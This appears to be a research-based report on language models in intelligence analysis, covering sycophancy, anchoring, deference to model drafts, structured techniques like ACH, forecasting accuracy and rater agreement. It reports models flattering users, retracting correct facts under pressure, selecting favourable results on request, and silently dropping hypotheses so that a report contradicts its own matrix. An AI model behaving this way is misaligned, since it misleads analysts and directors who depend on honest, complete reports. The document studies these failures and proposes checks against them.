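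People do seem to prefer chatbots that agree with them. Lee's Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026) describes an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Participants whose chatbot validated their views enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use the chatbot again, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and explained their thinking at greater length. A chatbot with no special instructions had about the same effect as the validating one.

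A companion article, *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), describes a larger study published in *Science* in March 2026. After talking to a flattering AI, its 2,405 participants were surer that they were right and trusted the AI more. Both studies were about personal advice, but an agency could easily create the same incentive to flatter if it let directors rate the analyses they receive and chose its tools by those ratings.

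A model that gives in to the user may still be able to produce the right answer. In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël reports that a sycophantic model can state a fact correctly when the question is neutral, then retract it when the user says the opposite. In ten of eleven small open models, Noël traced this behavior to a single matrix of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If larger models work similarly, developers may be able to correct the fault without retraining the whole model. More usefully for directors, asking again in a new session, without the opinion, may bring back the better answer.

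Approval doesn't explain, though, why a request for good news produced an overconfident negative conclusion, or why a model interprets the same data differently for alcohol and a vaccine. And when Claude Code selected favorable results, it was following a direct instruction, and developers also train models to follow instructions.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing replies became slightly more common. Given how critical pressure changed the reading of a real effect, a less agreeable model isn't necessarily more accurate.

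That is a company's assessment of its own model, and it concerns general behavior more than data analysis. Outside tests have had mixed results. In October 2026, Seo and colleagues found that all 14 open-weight models they tested still followed users' opinions, but GPT-5.6 Sol stayed steady in Yang's tests, so a commercial model can resist at least some framing. None of these experiments included the strongest models available in December 2026, so an agency would have to test those itself.

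### What a director can do about it

Asking a neutral question is the simplest remedy and probably the best first step. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, one response in 120 reached a wrong conclusion with neutral wording, compared with 52 in 120 under critical pressure. A request for complete honesty did no better, with four errors in 120. Directors should therefore remove the hint rather than keep it and add an appeal to objectivity. *Intelligence Without Integrity* recommends asking what the evidence supports instead of how it supports a given hypothesis.

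A neutral question doesn't stop a model from drawing on its beliefs about the countries named. Yang's prompts were neutral, and the answers still varied with the labels. A director could rerun the analysis with the countries' names replaced by letters. This would also remove real knowledge about the countries, so the second answer is not automatically better. But if the two answers differed greatly, the director could see how much of the conclusion came from the model's background beliefs rather than the evidence in the file.

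It also helps to fix the rules in advance, provided that they are written by someone who doesn't know the director's suspicion. For ACH, that person could decide what would justify a score of −2 for each item of evidence, how large a lead one hypothesis needs before the report calls it "likely," and what the report should say if the lead is smaller. The model would then apply these rules and could not change them.

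The experiments suggest that more specific instructions would reduce the effect of framing but not remove it, since instructions cover only the choices their author thought of. Yang's clearer instructions still left a gap of 54 points. Miao and colleagues fixed exactly which quantity every agent should estimate, and agents with opposing beliefs still produced different results.

The director can check whether framing affects the conclusion by rerunning the analysis under the opposite framing. In the break-in case, this means adding a prompt that leans toward a criminal gang to the neutral and slanted prompts suggested earlier. If the ranking changes with the prompt, the director should not rely on any single run. If it stays the same, the conclusion has passed one test but could still be wrong. In the experiment with the small study, the supportive and critical prompts both produced mostly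 wrong conclusions, so the truth won't necessarily lie between the results of two opposite framings.

Miao and colleagues turn this idea into a number, which they call the m-value. Agents with opposing beliefs and with none carry out many analyses of the same data. The researchers keep every analysis that passes a review of its methods, then see where the reported result falls among them:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

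A small m-value means the reported result is unusual among the analyses someone could have defended. Suppose an agency fills in the break-in matrix 200 times under varied prompts. The director's version puts the foreign service two points ahead of the gang, but only 4 of the 200 versions put it ahead by at least that much. The m-value is 2 × 4/200, or 0.04, and the director should have to explain what is special about the submitted version.

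Miao and colleagues applied the measure to the human researchers' analyses of immigration and found that 13.5 percent had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the about 5 percent expected if the researchers had been reporting typical analyses. The full set of comparison analyses cost around $100, which an agency could afford for an important question but perhaps not for every report.

The m-value shows whether a result is typical, not whether it is true, because all 200 matrices may share a mistake or leave out the activists.

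The last remedy addresses a director who keeps rewording the prompt until the desired answer appears. Scientists guard against this kind of selection by preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. That works poorly for language models, because anyone can try out prompts on an existing model before registering the one that worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to the prompts, settings and rules, then running the analysis on the first suitable model released afterward.

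Thomas and colleagues tested whether prompts and settings that produced a false result on one model would do so again on the next release. They used two tasks where they knew there was nothing to find. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were written by an AI. In the other, models judged which of two days' meals had fewer calories, with no reason for the second day to be lower. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false result on one model, it failed to do so on the next release in 73.9 percent of cases for the reviews and 72.7 percent for the meals. They also ran a live trial, registering their plan in March 2026 and waiting for the next eligible model, which was Grok 4.20. Seven combinations had produced false results on the previous model, and six of them did not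 on the new one.

An analyst whose report is due the same day can't wait for a new model. The method better suits a standard ACH prompt that an agency plans to use for years and could recheck each time it upgrades its model. For urgent work, a reviewer might run the director's final prompt on a second model that the director has never had access to. Thomas and colleagues did not test this check, but it relies on the same observation, that a prompt tuned to one model often fails on another. It would help less if a director asked a slanted question once, in good faith, because many models may respond to the slant in the same way.

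## Do first numbers and first drafts anchor models and analysts?

A director can influence a model without hinting at a preferred answer. Suppose a prompt asks how likely a ceasefire is to collapse within six months and mentions that the estimate in last quarter's report was 20 percent. Even if the director has no wish to see 20 percent again, the model's estimate may end up closer to it than it would have without the reminder. This effect, called anchoring, differs from sycophancy in that it doesn't depend on a sign of what the user believes or wants. An anchor only has to come first, and it need not be evidence, unlike the early information in Whitesmith's tests of order effects.

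In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel and then estimate what percentage of United Nations members are African countries. Participants knew the wheel had nothing to do with the question, but according to UXmatters' *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), the median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw it stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65.

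Researchers measure this pull with the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (mean estimate with high anchor − mean estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the ceasefire, a team could run the prompt many times with the same evidence, mentioning 20 percent in half the runs and 80 percent in the other half. If the average estimates were 38 and 56 percent, the index would be 18/60, or 0.30. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. The wheel experiment gives about 0.36, using medians. An index of 0.30 could still change the wording of a report, because under ICD 203, 38 percent is "unlikely" and 56 percent is "likely."

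The index measures how much an anchor influences an answer, whether or not that influence is an error. If last quarter's estimate rested on good evidence, a model should give it some weight. Researchers therefore often use anchors that carry no information, so that any influence is a mistake.

In structured analysis, the director's number can anchor the model, and the model's draft can then anchor the analyst.

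### Numbers in the prompt

Early studies found anchoring in most of the models they tested. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Lou and Sun gave GPT models high and low hints, and the answers shifted in the same direction as the hints in all but 11 of 162 comparisons. In *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), Valencia-Clavijo found mostly the same pattern in six open models, though the size of the effect varied widely.

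Newer results depend heavily on whether the model already knows the answer. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models 50 factual questions with anchors that were too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. Some prompts presented the anchor as the output of an unrelated random number generator. On a logarithmic version of the index, those random anchors hardly moved the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored about 0.95. But Jhang dropped the formal anchoring test for GPT-6.1 Sol after a preliminary round suggested that it already knew many of the answers, in which case it would not need an anchor.

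The anchoring index of the open model gpt-oss-120b varied widely with the type of question. It was only 0.04 in Jhang's test. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the model's median index was 0 on general knowledge questions but between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, compared with about 0.49 for people. Telling the model that it was in an anchoring experiment did not reduce the effect. The paper also suggests, more charitably, that using the anchor may have been rational because it was the only information available about an invented quantity.

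Intelligence questions fall somewhere between these extremes. No model can recall whether a ceasefire will collapse next spring, but the file contains evidence besides last quarter's number. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when confident, even if their own answers were wrong, and followed anchors when unsure, even if their own answers were accurate. If that holds for intelligence questions, anchors will have the most influence on the questions with the least evidence.

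Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, came closer to an analyst's work by asking seven models to make management decisions on a 7- or 11-point scale. All seven moved toward the anchor, on average by 16 percent of the scale, or about a step and a half on the 11-point version. Of the six human biases Kraishan tested, only anchoring pushed the models in the same direction as people. Only five of the questions tested anchoring, however. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so newer ones may do better.

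The remedies have been disappointing. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring in Kraishan's experiment, but no model averaged much more than 1,600 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning at any setting, so the experiment did not test very long reasoning. Asking a model to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced the effect on all five questions, but only by about a tenth, and that reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.057). According to Jhang, anchoring in Lou and Sun's stronger models also persisted when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model to ignore the hint. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one cut Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

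Other teams have found less anchoring in reasoning models, including in price negotiations. Differences in test design may explain some of this disagreement. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) varied the model, the prompt, the distance and placement of the anchor, the question and the treatment of outliers, which produced 2,430 versions of one simple anchoring experiment. An agency would therefore have to measure the index for its own prompts rather than look it up.

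Leaving out last quarter's figure is simpler. ICD 203 requires a report to explain how its judgments differ from earlier ones, but the director can supply the figure after the model has given its estimate.

### A person's draft in the prompt

A draft gives a model much more to copy than a number does. The best evidence comes from medicine, where doctors list the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms (a differential diagnosis), much as analysts list hypotheses in ACH. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 published cases, with and without a simulated doctor's reasoning. When the doctor's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and zero for Gemini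 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. When the doctor's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, partly because they could copy it.

Telling a model to think independently may do little to prevent anchoring. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a system built on GPT-4 with 70 doctors. According to the trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the system was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers. Its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it could see those answers, and in 3 percent when it could not. The researchers checked only 58 cases, after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, but the gap is large. An analyst who pastes in a draft and asks for a second opinion may get much of the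 draft back.

Some of this is probably deference rather than anchoring, since the model has reason to think the doctor believes the draft. Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the doctor was not confident in the reasoning. With that statement, the three models they tested diagnosed correctly about as often with a misleading draft as they did alone, or slightly more often, and they still benefited from a good draft. The wrong diagnoses were still in the prompt, so their presence alone can't explain the whole effect.

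More reasoning helped some models here. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points with it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent improvement.

Lopez and colleagues also ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This filter removed 58 to 84 percent of the harmful next steps that models had copied from the doctor, depending on severity, and kept 73 percent of the helpful ones. But GPT-4o copied 30 percent of the potentially fatal steps in more than half of its runs, so the filter did not remove them.

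The simplest remedy is again to start a new session that contains only the evidence. Lopez and colleagues recommend a similar order for models that readily conform to the user. The medical results probably carry over better to listing hypotheses than to rating evidence. Published cases also have a known answer, and no opponent has planted false clues in them.

### The model's draft in front of the analyst

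Agencies plan to have models draft more of their analysis. In April 2026, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said AI tools in the agency's analytic platforms would "help draft key judgments" within a couple of years, according to Lawfare.

A wrong draft can mislead even experienced experts, as an experiment in mammography shows. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones.

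An analyst usually has more time to think than someone categorizing a scan, and can go back to the sources. But the analyst may not check them after a month of correct drafts, or when a report is due the same day.

Military cadets, the participants most like intelligence officers, did better. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Cadets gave an answer, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. On the easier trials, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the predicted rate of following wrong AI advice was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for university-educated members of the public of similar age. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested, but they hardly distinguished between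 AI and human advisers.

Military training may explain this, but the researchers couldn't isolate its effect, and they had surveyed the public three years earlier. The military participants resemble people who do intelligence work, but their task differed from that work. It took seconds, involved no language model and left little room for a persuasive explanation.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in actual medical practice, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's report on a patient and those of doctors who had not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a comparison of overall patterns in notes could miss a few cases in which a doctor adopted a serious mistake from the report.

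A model's draft can also make people less willing to admit uncertainty. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgment 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7 percent. The participants were not professionals, but the result matters for intelligence work, where the evidence often doesn't support any conclusion. An analyst who starts from a completed matrix may find it harder to say so.

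### Should the analyst judge first?

The obvious remedy is for analysts to record their own judgment before they see the model's. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with veterinary radiologists. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others only after making a provisional decision. Those who saw the findings from the start showed more anchoring, although it was minimal for life-threatening conditions. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but following it more closely brought only marginal gains because they also followed its mistakes. The radiologists nevertheless considered the AI more useful when its findings came first.

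People still move toward a model's answer after recording their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51 in their AI-assisted assessments, where 0 means keeping their own answer and 1 means adopting the AI's. An analyst who writes down 30 percent, sees the model's 70 percent and settles on 50 percent has given the model's estimate a weight of 0.5. In the study, time pressure increased the pull toward the AI's advice.

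Moving halfway can be reasonable. In the UK trial of ACH, averaging two or three people's estimates brought most of the improvement in accuracy, and a model could be one of the estimators. But the model has to produce its estimate without being given the analyst's, or the average counts the analyst's view twice.

Judging before seeing the AI's analysis may also make people less accurate. In the trial with 70 doctors, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent overall and those who saw it second scored 82 percent, a difference that could be chance. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second. The AI scored almost 90 percent on its own, so deferring to it was usually a good idea. An agency couldn't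 assume this about a forecast of a foreign government's intentions.

In the trial's group that judged first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the doctors saw the AI's analysis. Scores could not rise in the 61 cases that started with a perfect score. The trial therefore doesn't show that doctors refused to change answers they had committed to. The bigger problem may have been that the AI could see this group's answers and repeated many of them, which left it with less to add.

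Other medical research supports giving advice early. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites evidence that suggestions help doctors most before they form their first hypotheses and help little afterward. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis of 52 health care studies in which doctors who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it.

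It is harder to say how much good advice people reject once they have committed to an answer. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials, but this figure seems to include trials in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

Another option is for the model to supply evidence without a verdict. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested a design close to ACH, in which people saw the evidence for each hypothesis instead of a recommendation. Their average over-reliance score was 53, compared with 74 for people who received a recommendation, but they rejected more good advice, with an under-reliance score of 24 compared with 18. That trade-off seems reasonable where a wrong answer could do serious harm. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when the model was wrong, people who saw its judgment together with its confidence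 or its reasoning did significantly worse than unassisted raters. The decline was smaller and not statistically significant when they saw the judgment alone or no judgment at all. It is therefore risky to show an analyst a matrix with ratings and written reasons in every cell at the start.

For ACH, the best time to show analysts the model's output may differ by step. Analysts could list their own hypotheses, then see the model's list before anyone rates the evidence, because a missing hypothesis is hard to notice later and considering another takes little effort. The analyst and the model could then rate the evidence separately and review only the cells where they disagree.

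An analyst who lacks time to rate a large matrix by hand could record a provisional ranking and rate only the five or six items most likely to decide it. These records would also let the agency calculate how far its analysts move toward the model and, once events settle the question, whether doing so made them more accurate.

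## Do structured steps improve a model's own analysis?

A director who wants a model's help with the break-in could ask for an ACH matrix or just ask who was responsible. The matrix takes longer to make and read, so it ought to give a better answer. Heuer thought the steps changed how people reason. Researchers can test whether they also help a model by giving it the same cases with and without the steps.

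### Hypotheses with and without the techniques

The largest test of this kind is HypoArena, a benchmark of 988 cases that Zhong, Jiang and colleagues presented in *Before the Action* (July 2026). They built the cases from documents whose writers had reached a conclusion, including research papers, US accident investigations and companies' reports on their own computer failures. A model rewrote each document as the facts someone might have had beforehand, and a second agent checked that nothing gave the conclusion away. Experts reviewed 60 cases and passed 92 percent of them on every criterion.

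Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses to investigate. In three scientific fields, they gave one hypothesis and a plan for testing it. In finance, IT failures and safety investigations, they could give any number of hypotheses, with evidence for each. Every model answered directly in one condition. In the other, it could build its own sequence from a library of 12 techniques, including ACH, devil's advocacy and the premortem, with each step's output feeding into the next.

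These cases have no single correct list of hypotheses, so a judge model compared the lists in pairs. The judge was given the facts and two unlabeled lists, and it chose one of five verdicts, ranging from the first list being much better to the second being much better. Because a judge may favor the list it reads first, it judged each pair again in reverse order, and Zhong and colleagues averaged the two verdicts. They converted the results into ratings like those used in chess, which start at 1500 and depend on the strength of the opponents beaten.

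The average effect of the techniques across the 15 models was almost exactly zero, but individual results varied widely. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points, and its share of wins rose from 12 to 21 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 58 points, and its share fell from 72 to 57 percent. Eight models moved by less than 10 points. The effect was almost unrelated to how well a model did without the techniques (a correlation of −0.10), so an agency can't assume that they help only weak models or only strong ones.

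The type of task seems to matter more:

| Field | Hypotheses per case | Average change in rating | Models that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | One | −34 | 2 of 15 |
| Machine learning | One | −17 | 5 of 15 |
| Social science | One | −25 | 4 of 15 |
| Finance | Any number | +24 | 11 of 15 |
| IT failures | Any number | +13 | 10 of 15 |
| Safety investigations | Any number | +38 | 12 of 15 |

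Intelligence questions have most in common with safety investigations, where the model has to explain an event from scattered records, so the result is more encouraging for SATs than the overall average suggests. Even Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 9 to 18 points in the last three fields, compared with 75 to 129 in the scientific ones. But Kimi K2.5 accounts for much of the gains. Without it, the average gains would be 11 points in finance and 27 in safety. And when the judge scored Kimi K2.5's financial hypotheses individually instead of in pairs, they did slightly worse with the techniques.

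To check the judge, experts in finance, social science and biomedicine compared 1,500 pairs themselves. Zhong and colleagues measured how well the two rankings of models agreed with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The overall figure was 0.90, meaning the experts and the judge put about 95 percent of pairs in the same order. In biomedicine it was only 0.53, or about 76 percent. This agreement supports the judge's ranking of models well, but it supports the judge's assessment of the techniques less strongly, because the experts' ranking doesn't separate answers that used the techniques from those that didn't. Also, none of these experts looked at safety cases, where the techniques seemed to help most.

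HypoArena also measures how good the hypotheses look given the facts, not whether they were true. Zhong and colleagues anonymously entered hypotheses drawn from the original documents, and the judge ranked three models' direct answers above those hypotheses. The judge never saw the investigators' conclusions, so a model could win with a well-argued explanation that the investigators had ruled out.

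### Candidate compression

Zhong and colleagues suggest one way the techniques can backfire, which they call candidate compression. In several of the runs they inspected, a model found many plausible explanations during the intermediate steps but submitted only a few.

In the break-in case, the model might brainstorm a list of suspects that includes a foreign service, a criminal gang, a dismissed employee and activists. Several steps later, it submits a polished comparison of only the foreign service and the gang. If it dropped the activists before filling in the ACH matrix, it never scored them. If it dropped them afterward, the report contradicts the matrix, where they would have ranked first. Either way, the reader sees a shorter list than the model produced, with no explanation.

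Zhong and colleagues don't report how often this happens, and they call it only a possible cause of the poor results. It would fit the losses in the scientific fields, where the model had to reduce everything to one hypothesis. They also found that weaker systems often merged several mechanisms into one vague claim, which could have the same effect. The steps may also have added little because nearly all of these models already reason at length before answering.

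The benchmark may understate how much compression hurts an intelligence analyst's work. Its judge is instructed to favor a few well-grounded hypotheses over many loosely grounded ones, and to look for the weakest hypothesis in each set. A model could therefore lose points for following Heuer's advice to keep unproven hypotheses.

### Ratings of single cells

Rating a single cell of an ACH matrix is a much narrower task than listing hypotheses, and an older result suggests models do it well.

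In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for an attacking F-14 fighter. The philosopher Paul Thagard later represented the captain's decision as a network of 21 statements and marked by hand whether the statements in each of 36 pairs were consistent. In *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, Huntsman and Thomas (2025) had ChatGPT 4 rate each of those pairs ten times. They examined the four largest disagreements between its median ratings and Thagard's marks, preferred ChatGPT's rating every time, and called its performance "superhuman."

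That claim is too strong, because Huntsman and Thomas judged the four cases themselves, and two of them were not errors on Thagard's part. Huntsman (2025) acknowledges in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* that Thagard knew an F-14 could be taking off but marked the two statements as inconsistent for technical reasons.

In a third case, ChatGPT rated whether an intention to attack fit with the aircraft's failure to answer radio warnings, and cited technical faults as a possible reason for the silence. That would be a poor reason in an ACH matrix, because an attacker would be expected to stay silent anyway. A faulty radio helps explain why an airliner would be silent, so it belongs in the airliner's column. Only the fourth case looks like a clear improvement. ChatGPT considered that airliners emit navigation and communication signals, which makes a lack of signals evidence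 against the aircraft being an airliner.

The prompt also included extracts from the official investigation. The investigators knew that the aircraft was an airliner, so hindsight may have influenced the ratings. Still, a 2023 model's ratings were reasonably close to a careful human's on most of the 36 pairs, and current models should do better.

Filling in a whole matrix is harder than the task ChatGPT had, because Thagard had already chosen which 36 of the 210 possible pairs mattered. Huntsman and Thomas separately gave models up to 23 simple made-up statements, such as "the living room is hot," and asked for all the relations between them at once. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 0.90 out of 1 when few of the statements were related but 0.69 when most were. An ACH matrix is more like the second case because every cell needs a rating.

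This is a reason to have the model rate each cell in a separate prompt and have ordinary software compute the totals, as Huntsman recommends. But a model given one report at a time can't detect when five of them come from the same informant, so someone would have to check for shared sources first.

### Splitting a question into parts

Analytica, a system published in April 2026, uses a different structure, and its developers tested it against real outcomes. Cheng, Richardson and Chin (2026), in *Analytica*, start with a proposition, such as that buying Nvidia shares is the best strategy for the next year. A model splits it into smaller propositions, and splits those again, until it has about ten that it can check directly. Separate agents look for evidence on each one and score it from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A model then chooses weights, and the system works back up to the original proposition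 with a weighted sum:

score = constant + (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + …

Suppose the proposition is that a ceasefire will collapse within six months. One part, that a side will break its terms within a month, scores 0.6 and has a weight of 0.5. Another, that the mediators will withdraw, scores 0.3 and has a weight of 0.3. With a constant of 0.05, the total is 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.09, or 0.44. If a new report raises the first score to 0.9, the total becomes 0.59. An analyst can update one score this way without redoing the rest. Unlike ACH's inconsistency score, the total also counts evidence for the proposition.

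Splitting the question helps partly because random errors cancel out. If four parts have equal weights and independent errors, the total has a quarter of the variance of a single part. A slant from the director's framing would not cancel. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best when the parts are independent and that the model can choose bad weights.

The test used OpenAI's o3 model on 736 events from prediction and financial markets, all of which ended after the model's training data did. A forecast counted as accurate if the model gave the highest score to the option that paid best. Random guessing was right 48 percent of the time.

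| Method | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Web search alone | 53.9% | $0.02 |
| Web search with Forest of Thoughts | 60.7% | $0.55 |
| Web search with Analytica | 65.6% | $0.26 |
| Deep Research alone | 63.0% | $4.02 |
| Deep Research with Analytica | 71.1% | $14.10 |

Deep Research is an OpenAI agent that searches the web at length and writes a report. Forest of Thoughts, which combines several lines of reasoning about the whole question, cost twice as much as Analytica and did worse, so extra spending alone doesn't explain Analytica's advantage.

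Most of the gain came from splitting the question. With web search, the model reached 63.2 percent when it read the findings on each part and chose the overall score itself. The weighted sum added only 2.4 points. Combining the parts with logical rules such as "and" and "or" reached 57.6 percent. Those rules are fragile because "and" multiplies the scores. Five parts at 0.9 give 0.59, but if one is wrongly scored at 0.3, the product drops to 0.20.

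Analytica's structure made the model better at picking the more likely option, but its probabilities were barely more useful than always saying 50 percent. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always saying 50 percent on two-way questions scores 0.25. Web search alone scored 0.267, and Analytica improved this to 0.242. Even with Deep Research, the score was only 0.228.

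### Instructions to think differently

Analytica looks up evidence for each part. Only telling a model to follow a technique seems to achieve much less. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and colleagues (2025) tested 37 added instructions on 100 questions about events that ended in December 2024. The four models, all from 2024, had no access to news.

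Asking the model to do a premortem, list pros and cons or simulate a debate made no reliable difference, and neither did warning it about overconfidence. Asking it to start from the base rate, meaning how often similar events had happened, helped slightly in one analysis but not in the stricter one. It also didn't help in a second experiment, where the researchers combined it with other instructions. This suggests that base rates, which ACH leaves out, are worth including, though the evidence is thin.

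Two instructions clearly made the forecasts worse. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning raised their Brier score by 0.030, and telling them to propose, evaluate and select answers raised it by 0.033. The second instruction most resembles ACH. Since the models averaged about 0.22, either instruction removed nearly all of their advantage over always answering 50 percent.

The fault probably lies in the numbers the models put into Bayes' rule, not in the rule itself. With the Bayesian instruction, their forecasts averaged 20 points from the midpoint, compared with 13 for a plain question. Greater confidence can't fully explain the harm, because asking the models to reason step by step also made their forecasts more confident without making them less accurate. Current models may handle both instructions better, but Schoenegger and colleagues' results give an agency good reason to test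 a technique before making it standard.

### Scenario probabilities against real events

Scenario scoring depends on models giving sensible probabilities, and the best models now do so on many public questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were about as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving models with a fixed human baseline.

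For some questions, the benchmark also supplies the current price on a prediction market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark were less accurate than the market price. An analyst scoring scenarios for a secret matter has no market price to use.

Results on conflicts are weaker, though the most informative test used old models. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) asked GPT-4o and a Llama model directly whether conflicts would escalate, and compared the answers with the outcomes in 660 cases. Llama predicted escalation in every conflict that gets little coverage and was right about a quarter of the time. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in every heavily covered conflict, so it missed all the escalations there. A simple statistical model without the country's name as an input did better than both. The director can't learn anything about a particular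 case from scenario scores that are the same for every country in a category.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested stronger models on an unfolding geopolitical crisis. Their probabilities missed the outcomes by 28 percentage points on average, for a score of 0.72 out of 1. A model can raise its average score on this measure by exaggerating. For an event with a true probability of 70 percent, an honest forecast of 70 percent scores 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100 percent scores 0.70. An agency should use the Brier score instead, which gives honest forecasts the best average result.

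Asking several models may not add much. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding and Guo (2026) had four model agents forecast 104 matches. All four picked the same result in 92 percent of the matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Soccer has obvious favorites, so forecasts may differ more for a ceasefire, but similar scenario scores from four models still can't be treated as independent estimates.

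### Steps that add and steps that remove

Structured techniques plausibly help a model when they give it information or ideas it would not otherwise have used. Splitting a question into parts leads to separate searches for evidence, and asking about past cases brings in the base rate. Brainstorming from several perspectives can produce more hypotheses, which may be why the HypoArena results were better when models could submit more than one hypothesis.

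The risk comes from the steps that narrow the list of hypotheses, because each can remove the right one. Brainstorming, as HypoArena defines it, ends by cutting the list, ACH ranks the hypotheses, and the final write-up may keep only the top few. If a model does all of this in one run, the analyst has no chance to object to a cut.

Software could stop the model from dropping hypotheses without evidence by carrying each one through to the final report unless the model cites evidence that disproves it. Or the analyst can write the hypotheses. In one hypothetical use of *GroundWork*, an analyst writes two competing five-year judgments and then checks both against the documents. The model can't drop either judgment, but it may not suggest a third.

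An agency could measure compression directly by giving a model past cases in which the true explanation later emerged, then counting how often that explanation appeared in the intermediate steps and how often it remained in the final list. The cases would have to be recent or secret enough that the model could not already know the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that such leakage has spoiled many tests on past events. Running the same cases without the techniques would show whether the steps found more true explanations than they lost.

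## Does agreement between ratings show that they are right?

Intelligence agencies have few past cases with a known answer, so they use an easier check and see whether several raters give the same score. They use more than one rater to grade finished reports under ICD 203, and a director could similarly have a model fill in the same matrix ten times. Whether ten matching versions are as reliable as they look depends on why they match.

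### Fifteen people and 64 reports

Marcoci (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, identified three assumptions behind ICD 203: that people can apply its standards consistently, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. If the first is false, a report's grade depends on who reviewed it.

Marcoci and a larger team tested the first assumption in an experiment published in 2019. Fifteen people with graduate training in the humanities and experience marking essays scored 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems. They used the agencies' scale, which runs from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on most standards. The researchers left out the standard on consistency with earlier judgments because the invented problems had no earlier reports. Before scoring, the raters spent two hours practicing together and settling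 disagreements about what the scale meant.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports:

ICC = variation between reports ÷ (variation between reports + variation between raters + leftover variation)

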